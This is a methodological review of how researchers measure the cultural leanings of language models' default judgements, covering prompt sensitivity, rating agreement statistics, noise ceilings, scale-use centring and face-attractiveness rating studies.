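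The asterisks, which mark significance, are more reliable than the effect sizes. For scales and roles, the effect size is the standard deviation of three averages. For the other two columns, it is the difference between two averages, each multiplied by its group's share of the ratings. This formula halves the real difference when the groups are the same size, and it can show an effect between groups of unequal size even if their averages are the same. The significance test avoids this problem because it compares each effect with the effects that appear when the ratings are shuffled between groups of the same sizes.

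The effect of reasoning is also hard to interpret. The prompt asked for reasons before the rating, but its answer template put the rating first. A model writes its answer in order, so reasons written after the rating cannot affect it. Other evidence suggests that the effect of reasoning also depends on how the model chooses each word. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared models' answers to the World Values Survey with American averages. When Mistral always chose the most probable word, reasoning before answering doubled its mean squared difference from the Americans, from 0.094 to 0.188. When it chose words at random in proportion to their probability, reasoning nearly halved the difference, from 0.041 to 0.022. For comparison, Germans and Iranians differ by 0.069 on the same measure.

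Comparative and absolute ratings may differ without being inconsistent. A model can rate both letters as good, giving each a 4, which counts as no preference, and still slightly favour one when it compares them directly. People also judge differently in the two formats. The effect of reversing the options has no such explanation, so it weakens claims about culture more.

Khan and colleagues also showed that a finding can depend on the response format. Mazeika and colleagues had used forced choices and reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. The preference may still be real, since a neutral option also lets a model avoid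 an awkward question. But a researcher who used only one scale would have drawn a much more confident conclusion than the evidence allows.

### Whether a model has a cultural position

If a model's answers move further with the format than countries differ from one another, a single set of answers cannot place the model among those countries. Its average over many formats might still do so. Nguyen and Ahmad tested this with 12 models and ten questions from a well-known map of cultural values. They asked each question in 30 wordings, which varied the description of the "human being" and the tone of the prompt (neutral, friendly or combative). They also repeated one wording ten times. For each model and question, they then calculated

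noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across runs + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved one of the small Qwen models by only 0.1. Even so, with the neutral tone, all ten models that could be placed fell in the self-expression half of the map, as models had in earlier work.

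These results are compatible because the ratio compares noise with the differences between *models*. If all 12 models had the same position, the denominator would be close to zero and the ratio would be very high, even if the group clearly lay in one part of the map. The evidence therefore supports the broad claim that models lean towards self-expression when asked these questions in English. A more precise claim, such as that a particular model is nearer to Sweden than to Canada, would also require the researcher to show how far the model moves between wordings.

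Stability also depends on the kind of question. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured how often models from four families kept to their most common answer when the prompt changed. The average was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for questions about opinions and values. On the opinion and value questions, swapping words for near-synonyms left consistency at 0.933, but reordering the answer options reduced it to 0.328. A question that asks for a number from 0 to 100 has no options to reorder, so it should avoid the largest of these problems.

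Judgements of concrete cases may also be more stable. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about values varied by 9.3% of their average across five wordings, while decisions in particular scenarios varied by only 2.5%. Rating a particular street is arguably more like the scenarios than the questionnaire, although it is an appraisal rather than a decision. Stability in one kind of task is weak evidence about another, since *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) found that the values models expressed correlated only weakly with their choices of action.

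### Language and the meaning of words

Changing the language of a prompt also changes its wording. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) had seven models rate "a human" and "an AI system" from 1 to 7 on eight attributes, such as creativity and trustworthiness. Tian worded each question four ways in English and four in Chinese, and ran each prompt five or eight times, collecting 6,784 responses.

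Repeated answers to one prompt were very consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean no variation between runs). But the gaps between the human and AI ratings correlated at only 0.53 on average between two wordings, and at 0.56 between the two languages. A researcher who used one wording and only compared repeated answers to it would have greatly overestimated how stable the answers were.

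Tian found that translation choices could explain differences between languages that might otherwise look cultural. The English question about being "emotionally perceptive" became a Chinese one about being considerate and understanding of others. Models gave a calculator 1.27 on the English version and 4.00 on the Chinese one. For "a human", the Chinese prompts used *rénlèi*, which can mean humankind. When Tian replaced it with *yí gè rén*, "a person", the creativity rating fell by 1.47 points, perhaps because humankind includes people like Mozart, while most individuals are less creative. Local-language prompts can still be useful, and Eriksson and colleagues tried them, along with a changed scale, in their 90-society test. But a study that compares defaults across languages first needs evidence that the questions are equivalent, as a survey of people would.

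### Missing answers and vanishing models

In Tian's data, 13.7% of the responses contained no usable rating (21.0% in English and 6.5% in Chinese). Most of the English failures came from one model, Mixtral. Tian limited responses to 12 tokens (words or parts of words), and nearly all the failed responses reached that limit, often while still leading up to a number. In a later test, a limit of 150 tokens raised the usable share only from 84.7% to 87.7%, because Mixtral then produced many outright refusals.

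Models usually refuse some questions more often than others. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate the justifiability of homosexuality or abortion in any of the 30 wordings, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, refused the question about national pride. If a researcher drops such items, the default covers only the less contentious questions, on which cultures may differ least. A provider's filter may also block a photograph before the model rates it.

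Models can also become unavailable. The service that Tian used in June 2026 had retired all seven models by the end of August. Because the developers had published the models' weights, Tian could run the same versions elsewhere in September, and the average results for the eight attributes correlated with the June ones at 0.98. Researchers can't do this with a closed model once the company withdraws it, and the company can also change a model without renaming it.

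### Why 50 runs are not 50 raters

A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and each run samples from those probabilities. Running a prompt 50 times therefore gives a better estimate of how likely the model is to give each answer to that prompt, but it doesn't show how the model would answer other prompts or how other models would answer.

In an invented example, 50 residents give a street an average safety rating of 60, with a standard deviation of 20, and 50 runs of a model average 61, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of 50, or 2.8 for the residents and 0.28 for the model. If the sample is fair, the residents' average estimates what other residents would say. The model's smaller standard error shows only how precisely its average estimates what this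 model returns to this prompt.

Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that treating repeated answers as if they came from different people exaggerates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give an example in which the model is also biased. In it, 40% of real students can answer a test question, but 60% of the model's simulated students can. With up to six simulated students, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. With 18 or more, it is narrow but excludes the true 40%, and adding more simulated students only narrows it further around the wrong value.

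Libovický takes the opposite view and treats each conversation with a model as comparable to one respondent, on the theory that a model contains many agents. The study's own results count against this. People's answers to different questions are correlated, so religious respondents, for example, may also hold more traditional views of the family. Libovický compared these correlations and found distances of 0.64 to 0.95 between countries. The distance between the models' conversations and American respondents was at least 1.17, and it was 1.62 for the version of Mistral whose average answers were closest to the Americans'.

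Using several models has limited benefit because they tend to make similar errors. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings matched the average human rating about as well as the combined ratings of two randomly chosen people did. Adding more people improved the match substantially, but adding more models helped only a little.

Extra runs reduce the error in a model's average rating more when the researcher spreads them over different wordings. Suppose that the average rating varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points, and between runs of one wording with a standard deviation of 2. Fifty runs of a single wording give a standard error of √(4² + 2²/50), or about 4.0 points. Five runs of each of ten wordings, also 50 runs in total, give √(4²/10 + 2²/50), or about 1.3 points.

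### What a study should report

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select a format after seeing its results. Nguyen and Ahmad ask for at least one alternative prompt and a measure of spread beside every position on a map. For others to reproduce a default judgement, a study needs to report at least:

- the exact version of the model, the service that ran it and the dates
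- which of the three requests it used, with the full text of every prompt, including any role or standing instructions
- the language of the prompts, and who translated and checked them
- the scale, its labels and their order, and whether the model saw items singly or together
- whether the model reasoned before answering, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the limit on the length of answers
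- the number of wordings and of runs per wording, with the spread across each reported separately
- the number of refusals and other unusable answers for each model, language and group of items, and how the analysis treated them
- the raw answers, since a closed model may no longer be available to anyone who wants to check them

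## How agreement with regional samples is measured

A researcher who has human averages and stable model ratings for the same items can measure how well the two agree in several ways. With one region, as in the example of Models X, Y and Z, the researcher can only compare across items. With several regions, the researcher can also compare ratings of a single item across regions, and a model can do well on one type of comparison and badly on the other.

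In the table, *h* is the average rating that people in a region gave an item, *m* is the model's estimate for the same item and region, and SD is the standard deviation.

| Measure | Formula | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | average of m − h, ignoring signs | the overall size of the errors | whether level, spread or order is at fault |
| Level offset | average of m − h, keeping signs | ratings that are generally too high or too low | errors that cancel out |
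| Within-region correlation | r across items, for one region | whether the items are in the right order | level, spread, and most differences between regions |
| Cross-regional correlation | r across regions, for one item | whether the regions are in the right order | level, and how far apart the regions are |
| Compression | SD of m ÷ SD of h, across regions, for one item | whether the regions are too alike or too different | which regions are high and which are low |

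Both correlations use the same formula:

r = Σ(m − m̄)(h − h̄) ÷ √(Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(h − h̄)²)

m̄ and h̄ are the averages of m and h. The sums run over items for a within-region correlation and over regions for a cross-regional one. Subtracting the averages removes differences in level, and dividing removes differences in spread, so the correlation depends only on the order and relative spacing of the values.

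*A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads* calls level, spread and order "elevation", "scatter" and "shape". If researchers don't know what to expect, it advises choosing two very different measures and checking whether they lead to the same conclusion.

### Three regions and two models

Suppose that people in three regions rate one behaviour from −2.5 to 2.5, and two models estimate the regional averages.

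| | Region A | Region B | Region C | Level offset | Mean absolute error | Compression | Cross-regional correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | | | | |
| Model P | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Model Q | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Model P's estimates average 0.1 and differ from that average by 0.4, 0 and −0.4. The human averages differ from their own mean by 1, 0 and −1. Each of the model's differences is 0.4 times the corresponding human difference, so the compression is 0.4 and the correlation is 1.0.

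Model Q gives the same three numbers but swaps regions A and B. Its average and spread are therefore the same as Model P's, and so is its compression. Its correlation is lower:

r = (1 × 0 + 0 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.4)) ÷ √(2 × 0.32) = 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5

The level offset makes both models look excellent, because Model P's errors of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 nearly cancel out, as do Model Q's. The mean absolute error shows that Model Q is worse, but not why.

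Model P's fault is easier to correct than Model Q's. Subtracting 0.1 from Model P's estimates and multiplying by 2.5 gives exactly the human averages. The same correction turns Model Q's estimates into 0, 1 and −1, which have the right spread but still put A and B in the wrong order. A researcher would need to see some human ratings before knowing to multiply by 2.5.

Some studies combine compression and correlation into a single number, the slope of a line that predicts the model's estimates from the human averages. The slope equals compression times correlation, or 0.4 for Model P and 0.2 for Model Q. A slope of 0.2 means that, on average, the model reproduces a fifth of a real difference between regions. But a model with the right spread and a correlation of only 0.2 would also have a slope of 0.2.

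A real study needs more than three regions, or many items, because a model would order three regions correctly one time in six by chance.

### Why a high within-region correlation can mislead

In another invented example, people and a model rate four behaviours in three regions.

| | A: people | A: model | B: people | B: model | C: people | C: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing at a party | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
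| Reading on a bus | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Singing in a library | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Shouting at a funeral | −1.7 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.3 | −1.9 |

The within-region correlation is nearly perfect, at 0.97 in regions A and C and 1.00 in region B. But the model ranks the regions in exactly the reverse order for every behaviour, so the cross-regional correlation is −1.0. It also shrinks the differences between regions to a third of their real size.

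The within-region correlation hides both faults because the behaviours differ by up to four points or so, while the regions never differ by more than 0.6. Any model that rates laughing at a party far above shouting at a funeral will do well in every region. Even a model that ignored the region and always gave the average of all regions would have a within-region correlation of

SD between items ÷ √(SD between items² + SD of regional deviations²)

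provided that a region's deviations from the average are unrelated to the average itself. If the items have an SD of 1.0 and the regional deviations 0.4, this comes to 0.93.

Real data show the same contrast. For the everyday norms studied by Eriksson and colleagues, the average within-society correlation was between 0.83 and 0.87, depending on the model, but even the best model's average cross-regional correlation was only 0.33.

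Psychologists who study first impressions have a similar problem. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* separates normative accuracy, which comes from knowing what people are generally like, from distinctive accuracy, which comes from noticing how a particular person differs. Someone who assumes that a stranger has an average personality will often be roughly right without learning anything about them.

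Researchers can correct for this by subtracting each item's average across regions from both the human and the model ratings before correlating them within a region. In the invented table, the correlation for region A then falls from 0.97 to −1.0.

### Intraclass correlation

A researcher who wants one number that also responds to level can use an *intraclass correlation* (ICC). It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between items. There are two main versions:

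absolute agreement = item variance ÷ (item variance + bias variance + noise variance)

consistency = item variance ÷ (item variance + noise variance)

Bias variance comes from one source's ratings being generally higher than another's, and noise variance is everything else. The ICC for absolute agreement appears in papers as ICC(A,1) or ICC(2,1), and the ICC for consistency as ICC(C,1) or ICC(3,1).

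Model X rated each of five photographs 15 points too high. The item variance is 562.5, the bias variance is 112.5 and there is no noise, so consistency is 1.0 and absolute agreement is 562.5 ÷ 675, or 0.83. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) recommend reporting both values when there is bias, and treat consistency well above absolute agreement as a sign of bias.

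Unlike an ordinary correlation, both versions of the ICC also depend on the spread of the scores. Model Y, whose only fault was its narrow spread, has a correlation of 1.0 with the human scores, but its ICC is only 0.60 for consistency and 0.65 for absolute agreement. (The second figure is slightly higher only because both are estimates from just five photographs.) A low ICC for consistency can therefore result from the wrong spread as well as the wrong order.

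The result also depends on which items are rated. If the five photographs had been more alike, with human scores running from 45 to 55 instead of from 20 to 80, Model X's 15-point error would have reduced absolute agreement to 0.12. ICCs from different sets of faces or streets are therefore hard to compare.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that consistency is enough for picking the highest- and lowest-rated faces. However, it is not enough for decisions with a fixed threshold, such as the one about street lighting.

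### Tucker's congruence coefficient

When raters judge each face on many traits, a researcher can also ask whether the same traits go together in two sets of ratings. Tucker's congruence coefficient compares the traits' weights on a factor, called *loadings*, in one group (*x*) with those in another (*y*):

φ = Σxy ÷ √(Σx² × Σy²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient compares two groups' factor loadings using the correlation formula without subtracting the averages. Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, explain that multiplying all the loadings in one group by a constant does not change the coefficient, but adding a constant does. By convention, a value above 0.85 means the factors are fairly similar and one above 0.95 means they are equal, although there is no formal significance test.

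Those thresholds can be too generous when all the loadings are positive. Suppose three traits have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in human ratings, and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a model's ratings. The order is reversed, so the correlation is −1.0, but the congruence coefficient is 1.45 ÷ 1.49, or 0.97. Fischer and Karl compared a questionnaire in New Zealand and Brazil and obtained congruence coefficients of 0.97 and 0.98 for its two factors, but only 0.81 and 0.89 with a stricter correlation coefficient.

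The researcher also has to rotate the factors before comparing them. A factor analysis with more than one factor has infinitely many solutions that fit equally well, so two groups with the same structure can appear to have different loadings. *Procrustes rotation* turns one group's solution until it is as close as possible to the other's.

The coefficient applies only to which traits go together, not to the ratings of particular faces. The same is true of the analyses of faces in 11 world regions.

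### Sampling noise

Human averages are estimates. A second sample from the same region would give slightly different ones, so even a model whose judgements equalled the region's true averages would not match the sample's averages exactly. To find out how much of the disagreement is noise, a researcher can divide the raters at random into two halves, average each half's ratings and calculate the correlation between the two sets of averages, called the *split-half* correlation.

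Each half contains only half the raters, so its averages are noisier than those of the full sample. The *Spearman-Brown formula* corrects for this:

reliability of the full sample = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.60, the reliability is 1.2 ÷ 1.6, or 0.75, which means that a quarter of the variance in the averages is noise. For *n* raters whose individual ratings correlate with one another at r₁, the general formula is

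reliability = n × r₁ ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r₁)

This is why Cronbach's alpha can be high even when individual raters agree very little.

A single random split may produce unusually high or low agreement by chance, so many researchers average over several splits. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), for example, divided 25 participants into groups of 12 and 13 in 20 different ways.

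The *noise ceiling* is the correlation that a perfect prediction would have with the observed averages. It equals the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.75 gives a ceiling of 0.87. Researchers can calculate the ceiling from split-half reliability or from an intraclass correlation between raters. In *SCRIBE* (2026), the two methods gave ceilings within 0.005 of each other.

*Correction for attenuation* estimates what the correlation would be without noise:

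corrected r = observed r ÷ √(human reliability × model reliability)

Model reliability is estimated by splitting the model's repeated runs in the same way. If the observed correlation is 0.45, human reliability is 0.75 and model reliability is 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.45 ÷ √(0.75 × 0.90), or about 0.55. When the reliabilities are very low, the correction multiplies the observed correlation by a large and uncertain number, and the result can exceed 1.

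Reliability must be calculated for the same comparison as the correlation it corrects. A few raters are enough to establish that people in a region prefer laughing at a party to shouting at a funeral, but noise could easily hide a gap of 0.3 between two regions. Eriksson and colleagues therefore calculated reliability across societies, separately for each scenario. The average ceiling on the correlation was 0.90, so about a fifth of the variance between societies was noise. Correcting for this noise and for variation between model runs raised the best model's cross-regional correlation only from 0.33 to 0.40, so noise cannot explain most of the disagreement.

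Noise also affects compression. Suppose the true averages of several regions have an SD of 0.30 and each observed average has a standard error of 0.20. The observed averages will have an SD of about √(0.30² + 0.20²), or 0.36, so a model with exactly the right spread will have an apparent compression of 0.83. The covariance between the two half-samples avoids this problem because it includes only the variation that both halves share. This correction raised the compression of the four models in the everyday-norms study from 0.43–0.49 to 0.47–0.54.

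Random variation in the model's answers has the opposite effect, because it looks like real differences between regions. Using fewer runs made GPT-5.4 look better in a subset of the everyday-norms data. Its compression was 0.53 when Eriksson and colleagues averaged five runs, but 0.65 with only the first two.

None of these corrections removes a bias that a region's raters share. If everyone in region A gives high ratings, both halves of the sample will have high averages, and the split-half method will treat the difference from other regions as real.

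### The human ceiling

Researchers often compare a model's correlation with a human one, but they can choose from several human correlations. The table assumes 20 raters whose individual ratings correlate at 0.35 on average.

| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One person with one other person | 0.35 |
| One person with the average of the other 19 | 0.56 |
| The average of ten people with the average of the other ten | 0.84 |
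| A perfect prediction with the average of all 20 | 0.96 |

Grandas and colleagues analysed ratings of faces from about 2,500 people. The correlation was 0.35 between two individuals' ratings and 0.59 between one individual's ratings and the average of everyone else's. This fits the theory that, with very many raters, the second correlation should approach the square root of the first (√0.35 ≈ 0.59).

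A model that correlated at 0.70 with the average of all 20 raters would do better than a typical person but still fall well below the ceiling of 0.96. The model also has an advantage in this comparison. The person's ratings include passing whims and individual taste, while researchers usually average the model's ratings over many runs, which removes much of their random variation.

A model that comes closer to a society's average than most individuals do may still be poor at predicting how regions differ. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to a society's average everyday norms than 82% of that society's respondents were, but it was the least accurate of the four models at ordering the societies.

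A more demanding benchmark is how well one half of a human sample predicts the other. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 predict answers to 22 new questions before they were asked in a survey of the Baltimore area. They then ranked the questions by how differently full-time workers and unemployed people answered, using the model's predictions and each random half of the 1,161 respondents separately. The rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.55, and the model's ranking correlated with that of one half at 0.51, so for this purpose the model was nearly as informative as another 580 respondents.

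A model could correlate with one half of the sample at more than 0.55, the correlation between the two halves. Both halves contain sampling noise, but a perfect prediction would contain none, so it would correlate with one half at about √0.55, or 0.74.

Disagreement among raters puts a ceiling on how well any system can correlate with their ratings, so a low correlation can be less bad than it looks. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* reports a ceiling of 0.737 for safety ratings of 494 street images in Manchester and Huddersfield, with about seven ratings per image. Its system's correlation with those ratings was 0.262, just over a third of the ceiling. The researchers knew of no earlier study that reported such a ceiling for street-view safety ratings, which makes agreement figures in that field difficult to compare.

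### Two ways of locating a default

So far, *m* has been the model's estimate for a named region. A default judgement, *d*, is not tied to any named region, so the researcher has to locate it by measuring its distance from a reference point.

| | Distance from the model's regional answers | Distance from human averages |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for region A | average of d − m, ignoring signs | average of d − h, ignoring signs |
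| Data needed | answers to prompts with and without region A | default answers and a sample of people from region A |
| What a short distance means | the default resembles what the model returns for region A | the default resembles how people in region A rated the items |
| Main weakness | the model may be wrong about region A | people in region A may use the scale differently |

Written descriptions can be compared in the same two ways. Zhao and colleagues used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings pointing in similar directions. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. They measured the distance from each default description to the model's description of the same street under a regional framing. For British and Irish photographs, they also measured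 the distance to a description written by a person.

For numerical scores, they used a different measure, the *standardised shift*:

standardised shift = average of (regional score − default score) ÷ SD of the default scores across images

The shift keeps the signs of the differences, so opposite changes cancel out. If a regional framing raised the safety scores of half the streets by ten points and lowered those of the other half by ten, the shift would be zero even though every score had changed. The shift measures the standardised difference in overall level between the two sets of scores, so a small value does not show that they agree about individual streets.

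Comparing a model's default answers with its own regional answers has an advantage: any general habit of the model, such as avoiding the ends of the scale, affects both. But if the model has learned little about a region, the distance between the two may be short because it answers much as it does by default when the prompt names that region. A short distance alone does not show whether the default resembles a well-developed picture of the region or naming the region had little effect.

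### Scale use and centring

The distance between a model's ratings and the human average has a different problem, because it depends on how people use the scale as well as on what they think. In this invented example, a model and people in two regions rate the safety of three streets from 0 to 100.

| | Street 1 | Street 2 | Street 3 | Average | Distance from default | Distance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
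| Model's default | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | | |
| People in region A | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| People in region B | 55 | 65 | 60 | 60 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The model's default ratings are closer to region B's than to region A's, although region A rates every street exactly ten points higher than the model and so agrees with it about which streets are safer and by how much. If those ten points come from a habit of giving high ratings, the raw distances identify the wrong region as the better match.

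*Centring* means subtracting each region's average across all items from its ratings, and doing the same for the default. Region A's ratings become −10, 0 and 10, the same as the default's, while region B's become −5, 5 and 0.

*Clusters of cultures* cites evidence that people in Spain, Italy and Greece are more inclined to agree with survey statements, whatever their content, than people in Germany, France and England. If agreement is measured by the raw distance between ratings, a model's default judgements could therefore appear closer to those of northern or southern Europe partly because of this difference in scale use.

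Centring also removes the difference if people in region A really find all three streets safer. A balanced set of questions, half about safety and half about danger, reduces this problem. Acquiescence raises the answers to both halves, so centring removes it. A real difference in perceived safety raises the answers to one half and lowers the answers to the other, so it remains after centring.

Extreme responding changes the spread of ratings, which centring leaves unchanged. To correct for it, the researcher can also divide each region's centred ratings by their standard deviation. *Identifying differences in the experience of (in)authenticity* did this with its questionnaire responses, after finding that cultural background accounted for 9% of the variance in extreme responding and 11% of the variance in acquiescence.

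After this second step, only the order and relative spacing of the ratings remain. The average squared distance between two sets of ratings becomes 2 × (1 − r), so ranking regions by distance is the same as ranking them by correlation. If people in one region really see greater differences between good and bad streets than people elsewhere do, the ratings no longer show it.

Eriksson and colleagues ranked the survey ratings by their raw distance from the models' defaults. The models' estimates for named societies were generally too low. If their defaults were also too low, the raw distances would have favoured societies whose raters gave low ratings, even if those raters disagreed with the models about which behaviours were worst. Reporting distances both before and after centring is therefore useful.

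### Why a single default cannot show compression

A default is one number per item, the same for every region. If the default is 0.2 and the human averages in three regions are 1.0, 0.0 and −1.0, the estimate for each region is 0.2. The estimates have zero spread, so the compression is zero. This would be true of any model's defaults, even if the model gave perfect estimates when the prompt named a region.

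When the prompt names no regions, a model's ratings don't vary by region, so the cross-regional correlation is undefined because its formula would divide by zero. This can also happen when the prompt names regions. Claude Opus 4.6 gave one everyday scenario the same rating in all 90 societies, and Eriksson and colleagues counted that correlation as zero in one of their analyses.

A researcher has to ask the model about each region separately to measure compression, and about each group separately to measure flattening, because the model gives only one answer to a single question.

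A default can still have too narrow or too wide a spread across *items*, as Model Y's did, but this is a different property. In the everyday-norms study, the models' estimates for a single society were 1.3 to 1.6 times as spread out across scenarios as the survey ratings, although the same models' estimates differed too little between societies.

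## Faces and emotional pictures: models against existing human ratings

The cheapest way to compare a model with people is to reuse published ratings, since nobody has to recruit new participants. The model gets the same pictures and questions as the original participants. The drawback is that researchers can't change the pictures, the scale or the raters, which someone else chose, often years earlier and for a different purpose.

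### The Accelerator's faces

In 2025, researchers had three language models repeat the face-rating task of *To which world regions does the valence-dominance model of social perception apply?*, the Accelerator's study of 11 world regions. They used Tucker's congruence coefficient to compare the traits' loadings for each model with those for each region. On the first component, the general good-to-bad dimension, congruence was 0.97 or 0.98 with all 11 regions. On the second component, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.79.

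Almost any ratings that separate good traits from bad ones would produce the figures for the first component, so they are little evidence that a model agrees with the whole world. Suppose that six of 12 traits have loadings of 0.9 in region A and the other six have loadings of 0.6, while in region B the two groups swap places. (Bad traits would have minus signs, but these are the same everywhere and don't affect the result.) A model gives all 12 traits the same loading, 1. Its congruence with each region is 9 ÷ √(12 × 7.02), or 0.98. This is higher than the regions' congruence with each other, 0.92, even though the model's loadings reflect only which traits are good and not how the regions differ.

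The coefficients can identify the region that a model most resembles only if one region's is clearly higher than the others. On the first component, they differ by 0.01. On the second, they differ by up to 0.14, but even the highest is below 0.85, the conventional minimum for calling two factors fairly similar, so the closest region is only the best of 11 poor matches. Some regional samples were also so small that a new set of raters might change which region came first.

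It is also odd that the three models' coefficients are almost identical when their loadings are not. The researchers may have rotated each model's loadings to match each region's as closely as possible before comparing them, which could make different loadings nearly the same. If they didn't, different loadings should normally give different coefficients, at least on the second component, and a mistake in the tables would be the more likely explanation.

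Since congruence concerns only which traits go together, the more informative tests compare ratings face by face.

### Attractiveness

Kramer (2025), in *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs*, ran an early test of this kind. Kramer first showed ChatGPT pairs of faces and asked which face had more of a trait: attractiveness, dominance or trustworthiness. People had rated one face in each pair high on the trait and the other low. ChatGPT agreed with the human ratings on more than 85% of 360 pairs, according to Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT’s social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*. The test was easy, since guessing would give 50% and the pairs left out the middling faces, on which people disagree most.

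Kramer then had ChatGPT and 63 people rate 40 White faces for attractiveness from 1 to 7. The chatbot's ratings correlated at about 0.52 with the average human rating and at about 0.36 with a single person's ratings. When it rated the faces a second time, the two sets correlated at 0.64, compared with 0.74 for people. Part of the disagreement was therefore noise in the chatbot's answers, and correcting for that noise alone raises the correlation with the human average to 0.52 ÷ √0.64, or about 0.65.

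Agreement about trustworthiness does not make a rating accurate, because faces are a poor guide to character. A model that matched human ratings perfectly would also reproduce people's prejudices. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji treat judging character from faces as a human error and found that GPT-4o made it too. The model reliably inferred competence and trustworthiness from faces, even those of primates.

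Grandas and colleagues' study of attractiveness is much larger, with 102 faces, 2,513 human raters and four models. The models rated one face at a time, and the researchers averaged each model's ratings over 6 to 41 runs, depending on how much its answers varied. The last column of the table gives the reliability of a single run.

| | Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Level offset | Reliability of one run |
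|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.02 | | |
| GPT-5.3 | 4.41 | 1.39 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.53 | 1.51 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.69 | 1.67 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.21 | 2.19 | 0.32 |

Three of the models ranked the faces much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.76 with the human average. Grok's was 0.58, about the same as a typical person's. Absolute agreement with people was poor. The intraclass correlation between a model and one person ranged from 0.08 for Grok to 0.19, compared with 0.27 between two people. Claude, GPT and Gemini agreed far better with one another, at 0.67 to 0.81.

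The models also used less of the scale. None gave any face the lowest rating, and only Grok gave the highest. The standard deviations were 1.57 for people and 0.66 to 0.87 for the models, but these figures exaggerate the difference because they appear to describe single ratings, which vary between raters or runs as well as between faces. That would explain why Grok has the largest standard deviation of the four models even though Grandas and colleagues describe its range as the narrowest.

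An intraclass correlation of 0.27 between two people means that differences between faces account for about 27% of the variance in human ratings. The faces' average ratings would then have a standard deviation of about 1.57 × √0.27, or 0.8. The same calculation with the reliability of a single run gives about 0.5 for Grok, 0.6 for GPT and Claude, and 0.7 for Gemini. By this rough correction, the models' ratings were 60% to 85% as spread out as people's.

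Grandas and colleagues conclude that models "systematically overrate" beauty, which treats the human ratings as correct. But the scale ran from "much less attractive than average" to "much more attractive than average", so its midpoint, 4, presumably meant average. On average, people rated these faces a whole point below the midpoint, and GPT rated them less than half a point above it. If the faces were typical, GPT's average was closer than people's to the literal meaning of the scale.

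The researchers offer several speculative explanations for the offset. Training may reward agreeable answers, or safety measures may discourage low ratings. In the pilot, some models refused to rate attractiveness until the researchers told them to respond only with a number. The models' "average" may also come from a huge variety of pictures, many of them badly lit or unposed, so well-lit studio portraits look good by comparison. This is a version of the reference-group effect in cross-cultural surveys.

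The offset between model and human ratings varied between groups of faces, so subtracting a constant from every model rating would not fully correct it. People rated men 0.65 points lower than women, other things being equal, but the models rated them only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. After subtracting GPT's average offset, its ratings would still be about 0.2 points too high for men and 0.2 too low for women. All four models also rated Black faces higher relative to White ones than people did, by 0.34 to 0.44 points. There were only about 13 Black faces, so this difference may reflect those individuals more than the models.

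All five researchers work for Qoves, a company that sells personalised beauty advice and might welcome evidence that general-purpose chatbots flatter people. However, they registered their plan in advance, and anyone can check the results because the photographs and human ratings are public.

With public data, the models may have seen the photographs and ratings during training. The models' high ratings suggest that they weren't simply repeating the human scores, but remembering some of the data could still have improved their ranking of the faces. Dolan notes that this is less likely for Kramer's photographs, which are not openly available online.

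The human ratings come with the *Face Research Lab London Set*. "London" refers to where the faces were photographed, in April 2012, not to the raters, who took part online. Most raters were women, and they were aged 17 to 90, with an average age of 27. Grandas and colleagues found that the models agreed about equally well with raters of different ages, sexes and sexual preferences. They could not make this comparison for culture because the dataset doesn't record the raters' ethnicity or cultural background, so the study cannot show whether the models' defaults are closer to British, American or Indian taste.

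### Emotional pictures

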